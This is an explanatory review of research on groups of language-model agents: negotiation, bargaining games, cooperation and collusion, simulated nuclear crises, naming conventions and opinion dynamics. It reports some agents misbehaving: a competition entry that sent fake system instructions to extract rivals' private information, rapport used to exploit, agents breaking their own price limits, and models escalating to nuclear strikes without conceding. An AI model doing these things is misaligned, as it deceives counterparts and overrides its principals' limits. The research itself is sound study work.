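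An agent could be warm without being generous. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned to take as much as it could, and it did well. Before every negotiation, the overall winner ranked the issues and set a point at which to walk away. Different people wrote the entries, though, so those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

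Project Deal found no clear benefit from aggressive bargaining either. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimated the difference at around $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. With 69 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

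### Compared with people

Finding better deals mostly means creating a larger surplus, so experiments on price alone reveal little about whether agents do it better than people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used a game with more room for mutual gain. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another at 90, both can gain by swapping blue for green. The players take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in total.

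The researchers calculated the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off, then measured how much of it each group achieved. In the version with three colours, groups of people reached 59% and groups of language-model agents 62%. A program built for the game, which inferred what the other players valued from the offers they accepted and refused, reached 74% to 80% across the versions. People proposed fair trades that others often rejected, while the models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. Because people and models never played each other, the experiment did not test whether a person who bargained hard would exploit that generosity.

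The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current models can probably do better than 62%. In a newer study, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people preferred an AI advisor to the other forms of help, but groups gained most when they could delegate to an agent.

Agents may also be less likely to lose deals by holding out. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain without knowing each other's limits. The copies traded in about 92% of the cases where a trade was worthwhile. In related theoretical models, rational bargainers trade in at most about 74%, because each side risks the deal for a better price. The comparison is loose, since no existing theory matched the experiment exactly. Early versions of these agents also broke their own limits until the researchers told them repeatedly that the limits were absolute.

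A good price does not help much if the agent misjudges what its principal needs. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Recognising a fair negotiation

A judge who knows both sides' reservation prices can easily spot a misleading claim about them. Outsiders rarely know them, and the conversation may reveal little. After the self-play training in *Used Car Salesbots?*, the model wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, but its offers went past the other side's reservation price.

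The people an agent represents may not notice a disadvantage either. Project Deal's participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be chance. Participants may have been right that the deals were fair, since a couple of dollars is a small loss on a second-hand item. Larger losses might be easier to notice, but the experiment did not test any.

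Some manipulation is recognisable without knowing anyone's limits. One competition entry sent messages disguised as system instructions, which tricked opposing agents into revealing private information. This exploited the agents' readiness to follow instructions, which Kulveit had worried about. MIT Sloan reports that the entry did especially well at claiming value. Rapport used to extract information, as with "Therapist 2.0", is much harder to classify.

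### Do the agents need to talk?

An agent can do well in a negotiation game without negotiating. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted a teaching exercise in which six parties plan a sports complex. A deal consists of one option for each of five issues, so there are 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the two with a veto.

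In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), García, Hájková and colleagues added a baseline in which the lead negotiator read the opening description and proposed a final deal without hearing from the other parties. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 80% of games when all six agents talked. Alone, it succeeded in 80% when it could revise its plan over six rounds and in 90% when it had a single attempt. Only 77 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable, so choosing at random would have succeeded about 11% of the time.

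The opening description gave the lead negotiator most of the information it needed. An environmental league will oppose permanent ecological damage, and neighbouring cities will want compensation, so a compromise is easy to guess. The other agents didn't vote, because the program accepted for them whenever a deal met their minimum. They could influence the outcome only by persuading the lead negotiator. There was also little to gain from further talks once a deal was acceptable, because 62 of the 77 acceptable deals allowed no Pareto improvement.

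García and colleagues conclude that the game mainly tests whether a model can infer a compromise from the set-up and follow the required format. Their main comparison used only ten games per model, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single game. Communication may still have helped models reach unanimous agreement. Qwen2.5 32B got all six parties to agree in 30% of the games with communication and failed to do so alone, but its solo answer was the same every time, so it counts as only one attempt.

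The same check would be useful for other bargaining experiments. In the rice game, two agents that always named $2.10 would close every deal without exchanging messages. A version with prices but no messages would show whether the misleading claims affected the outcome. Project Deal is harder to solve this way because the agents first had to find out who owned a snowboard and who wanted one.

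## Cooperation, conflict and the behaviour of groups

Agents negotiating a car sale fail when they miss a deal or settle on one that both could have improved. Other groups of agents fail because they share a goal but get in each other's way, or because they cooperate when they should compete. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among people and AI systems, published a classification of such failures in February 2025. Kulveit and Gavenčiak were among the major contributors. Gavenčiak led the section on network effects, and Kulveit led the one on emergent agency, which covers goals and abilities that a group has but its members lack.

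*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether cooperation between them is desirable. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict, which is much broader here than in everyday use, means that agents whose goals partly clash miss a Pareto improvement. Alice and Bob's polite deal at $10,600 was a conflict in this sense, because an earlier handover at a slightly higher price would have left both better off.

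Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when sellers keep prices high together. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations that let algorithms set their prices. Assad and colleagues found that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

The foundation's report also describes seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that harm others.

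### Two cars and an ambulance

To show how agents with the same goal can fail, Hammond and colleagues simulated an ambulance approaching two cars from behind on a two-lane road. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers yield to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. A second type of model described each scene in words, and the two driver models then chose moves such as changing lane or keeping their speed. The trained pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 for a pair of untrained copies.

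The training taught the models incompatible habits, so a high failure rate is not surprising. The experiment also had no pair trained on the same country's rules, so it is unclear whether the training simply made the models worse drivers. Still, each model might have passed a driving test on its own. The danger is greatest when the cars have no time to communicate. If they could, one could signal its move and the other could adapt, since neither would gain from a false signal.

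### The prisoner's dilemma in different units

Talking may not be enough for agents to cooperate when their goals conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which each agent had to keep its penalty low. Each agent gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets 10.

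An agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, because its penalty is 0 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 6 instead of 10 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 6, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Playing repeatedly can help, because an agent can punish a defection in the next round. This threat is weaker when both agents know which round is the last, as they did here. Perfectly rational, selfish players would defect in round ten because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round.

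Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this should change nothing, just as it should not matter whether a price is in cents or dollars. They tested five commercial models in five languages, with each model playing against copies of itself, 10,000 pairs in total. Every model's cooperation rate changed with the size of the penalties.

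| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. Other models' cooperation rates changed in different directions, so the average across all five varied by only 15 points and describes none of them well. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale. Perhaps models handle fractions below one differently because they are rarer in the training text, but the experiment can't confirm this.

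The agents also had instructions to be either "cooperative" or "selfish". When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if they were told to be selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if they were told to be cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still did the opposite. A suspect in an interrogation might take "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, which would explain some of the reversed results, but not why Claude and Gemini changed with the size of the penalties.

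Within each model, the effect of payoff size was also about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the language in which agents cooperated most differed between models. The Arabic and Chinese prompts told agents to maximise a reward even though the outcomes were penalties, so some of the differences between languages may come from wording. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of payoff sizes within a single language.

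The agents' choices also depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. A model may therefore cooperate often in a repeated game without responding much to its partner, although the usual explanation for cooperation in such games is that players reward and punish each other. Restating the same payoffs in another unit may also change how often the model cooperates.

### Sharing a resource

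Many agents can face a similar dilemma at once, for instance when thousands of AI assistants use the same web service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models such problems with several games, including one in which agents share a resource that regrows after each harvest. A restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock, and a greedy agent takes all of it. If S is the stock left after a harvest and k is the maximum stock, the resource regrows to S + 2S(1 − S/k), capped at k.

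Suppose four agents share a full stock of 16. If each shows restraint and takes 2, the remaining 8 grow back to 16, and each agent collects 40 over 20 rounds. If one agent takes 4 instead, the stock recovers only to 13.5. The greedy agent keeps its extra 2, but the smaller stock reduces everyone's next harvest. If all four take 4 in the first round, nothing remains to regrow, and they get nothing for the other 19 rounds.

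Willis and colleagues had three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies in words and then turn them into programs, because asking a model for every move would be expensive in large groups. Some strategies were written for a selfish attitude and others for a collective one. In a simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users whose agents had earned more.

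After 2,000 generations of copying, the outcome depended heavily on how many agents shared each resource. On a scale from the worst possible total harvest (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four reached 91% and groups of 64 reached 15%. At the end, 56% of users had collective agents when groups had four members, and 19% did when groups had 64. In a game about contributing to a public good, groups of four reached 65% and groups of 64 reached 4%.

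Small groups help cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only cooperators. If half of all users have collective agents, about one in 16 groups of four will have only collective agents. Those groups do well, so others copy their members. A group of 64 will almost never have only collective agents, and in a mixed group a selfish agent earns more than its restrained neighbours.

The agents in this simulation could not talk, recognise one another or punish anyone, which are abilities people often rely on to protect shared resources. The result therefore applies best to large anonymous systems. It also depends on users caring only about their own agent's earnings.

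### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested conflict with much higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of this gap.

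No people played the same game for comparison. Every crisis also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat it as a contest. The absence of concessions is still striking, because a small concession can be the least damaging way out for both sides.

### How a group settles on a name

Groups can also develop habits that no member intended. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. In the version for language models, both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. New pairs then form. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a group, so it has no reason to aim for a name that everyone uses.

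In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of 24 agents agreed on a single name, within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of up to 200 agents did so too.

Some names won much more often than others, even when the agents had no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. When Llama 3.1 70B agents with empty memories chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. They nearly always kept a name after a match and switched after a mismatch, but by the third encounter they picked M 56% of the time.

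The bias arises because the model doesn't treat the two letters as interchangeable when it reads its history. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Each extra M then appears in another agent's memory, and the small advantage grows until every agent uses M.

Testing a single agent would reveal this bias if the agent were given a range of histories, but not if its memory were empty. The group therefore puts its members into situations where an existing but hidden asymmetry matters, rather than creating the bias from nothing.

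Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents had to always use an alternative name to overturn an established one. In earlier experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough. For language models, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% figure comes from a group of 48, where a single agent changed the whole group's convention. The agents in that group had a memory of three encounters instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway. An attacker with access to a few agents could do a lot of damage in such a group, but the wide range makes it hard to predict how many would be needed.

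### What changes with group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the naming game to much larger groups. The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his". An agent that remembers up to five encounters has 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, the researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing either word. They checked that simulations based on these probabilities closely matched live runs, and could then simulate thousands of agents without querying the model again.

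Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with similar individual preferences could also settle on different words. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

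The effect of group size was nonlinear. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100, and practically always in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can decide which word wins. Such luck averages out in a large group, and a simple equation predicts what happens. Let x<sub>k</sub> be the share of agents with memory k, and let P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then:

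dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>P<sub>k</sub>(i, j)

The first term counts agents whose memories change from k to something else, and the sum counts those whose memories change to k. The group stops changing when the two balance, which usually happens once every agent remembers only one word. In most cases, either only one of the two words is stable, or both are stable but a group that starts with empty memories always moves towards the same one. One exception is that large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "old" or "young", and the equation correctly predicts that they would remain mixed.

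This result partly supports the ACS hypothesis that groups can be easier to predict than their members. A single GPT-4o agent's first choice is close to a coin flip, while the choice of a thousand agents is nearly certain. The group is more predictable because the agents' random variation cancels out while the biases they share as copies of one model add up.

The prediction also requires detailed knowledge of the individual agent. Flint and colleagues had to measure its response to every possible memory, because neither its first choice nor the behaviour of a small group would have been a reliable guide. Kulveit had hoped that a science of interactions could often do without such details. The naming game is also about as simple as interactions get, with two words, short memories and every agent equally likely to meet any other. Groups still developed biases that grew with group size in a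 version where agents briefly explained their choices, but real tasks have far too many possible histories to list in a table.

### Persuasion or a built-in opinion

Agents that agree after a discussion may not have influenced each other. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement), and the researchers measured both agents' opinions after each of five rounds.

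Suppose one agent starts at −1 and the other at 0, and both end up at +1.5. If they had only persuaded each other, they would have ended up somewhere between −1 and 0. Something else must have pulled them upwards, most likely an opinion that the model acquired in training. Brockers and colleagues tried every combination of starting opinions and fitted a statistical model to the changes. In simplified form, the expected change in agent i's opinion is:

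α(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>) + β(b − x<sub>i</sub>) + other biases

Here x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the two agents' current opinions, and b is the opinion the model leans towards on that topic. A large α means agents move towards each other, and a large β means they move towards b. The full version also lets each effect fade over time. The other biases include a tendency to agree with any statement, which the researchers detected by also asking about the opposite statement, and a pull towards or away from the first opinion expressed.

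The built-in opinion explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor in all six models. Opinions moved mostly in the first round or two. Interaction mattered relatively more for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but their opinions moved the least, so this partly reflects weak biases rather than strong persuasion. When the researchers trained another model, Mixtral, on messages with a particular view of climate change, its built-in opinion shifted toward that view. The study covered only pairs of agents and no reasoning models, so larger groups of current models may behave differently.

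Agents that all run on the same model may agree because they shared an opinion from the start. This is a problem for proposals that rely on debate, including the ACS idea of letting several agents discuss a borderline request. An easy check would be to ask one agent before any discussion, much as García and colleagues added a lone negotiator to the sports-complex game.
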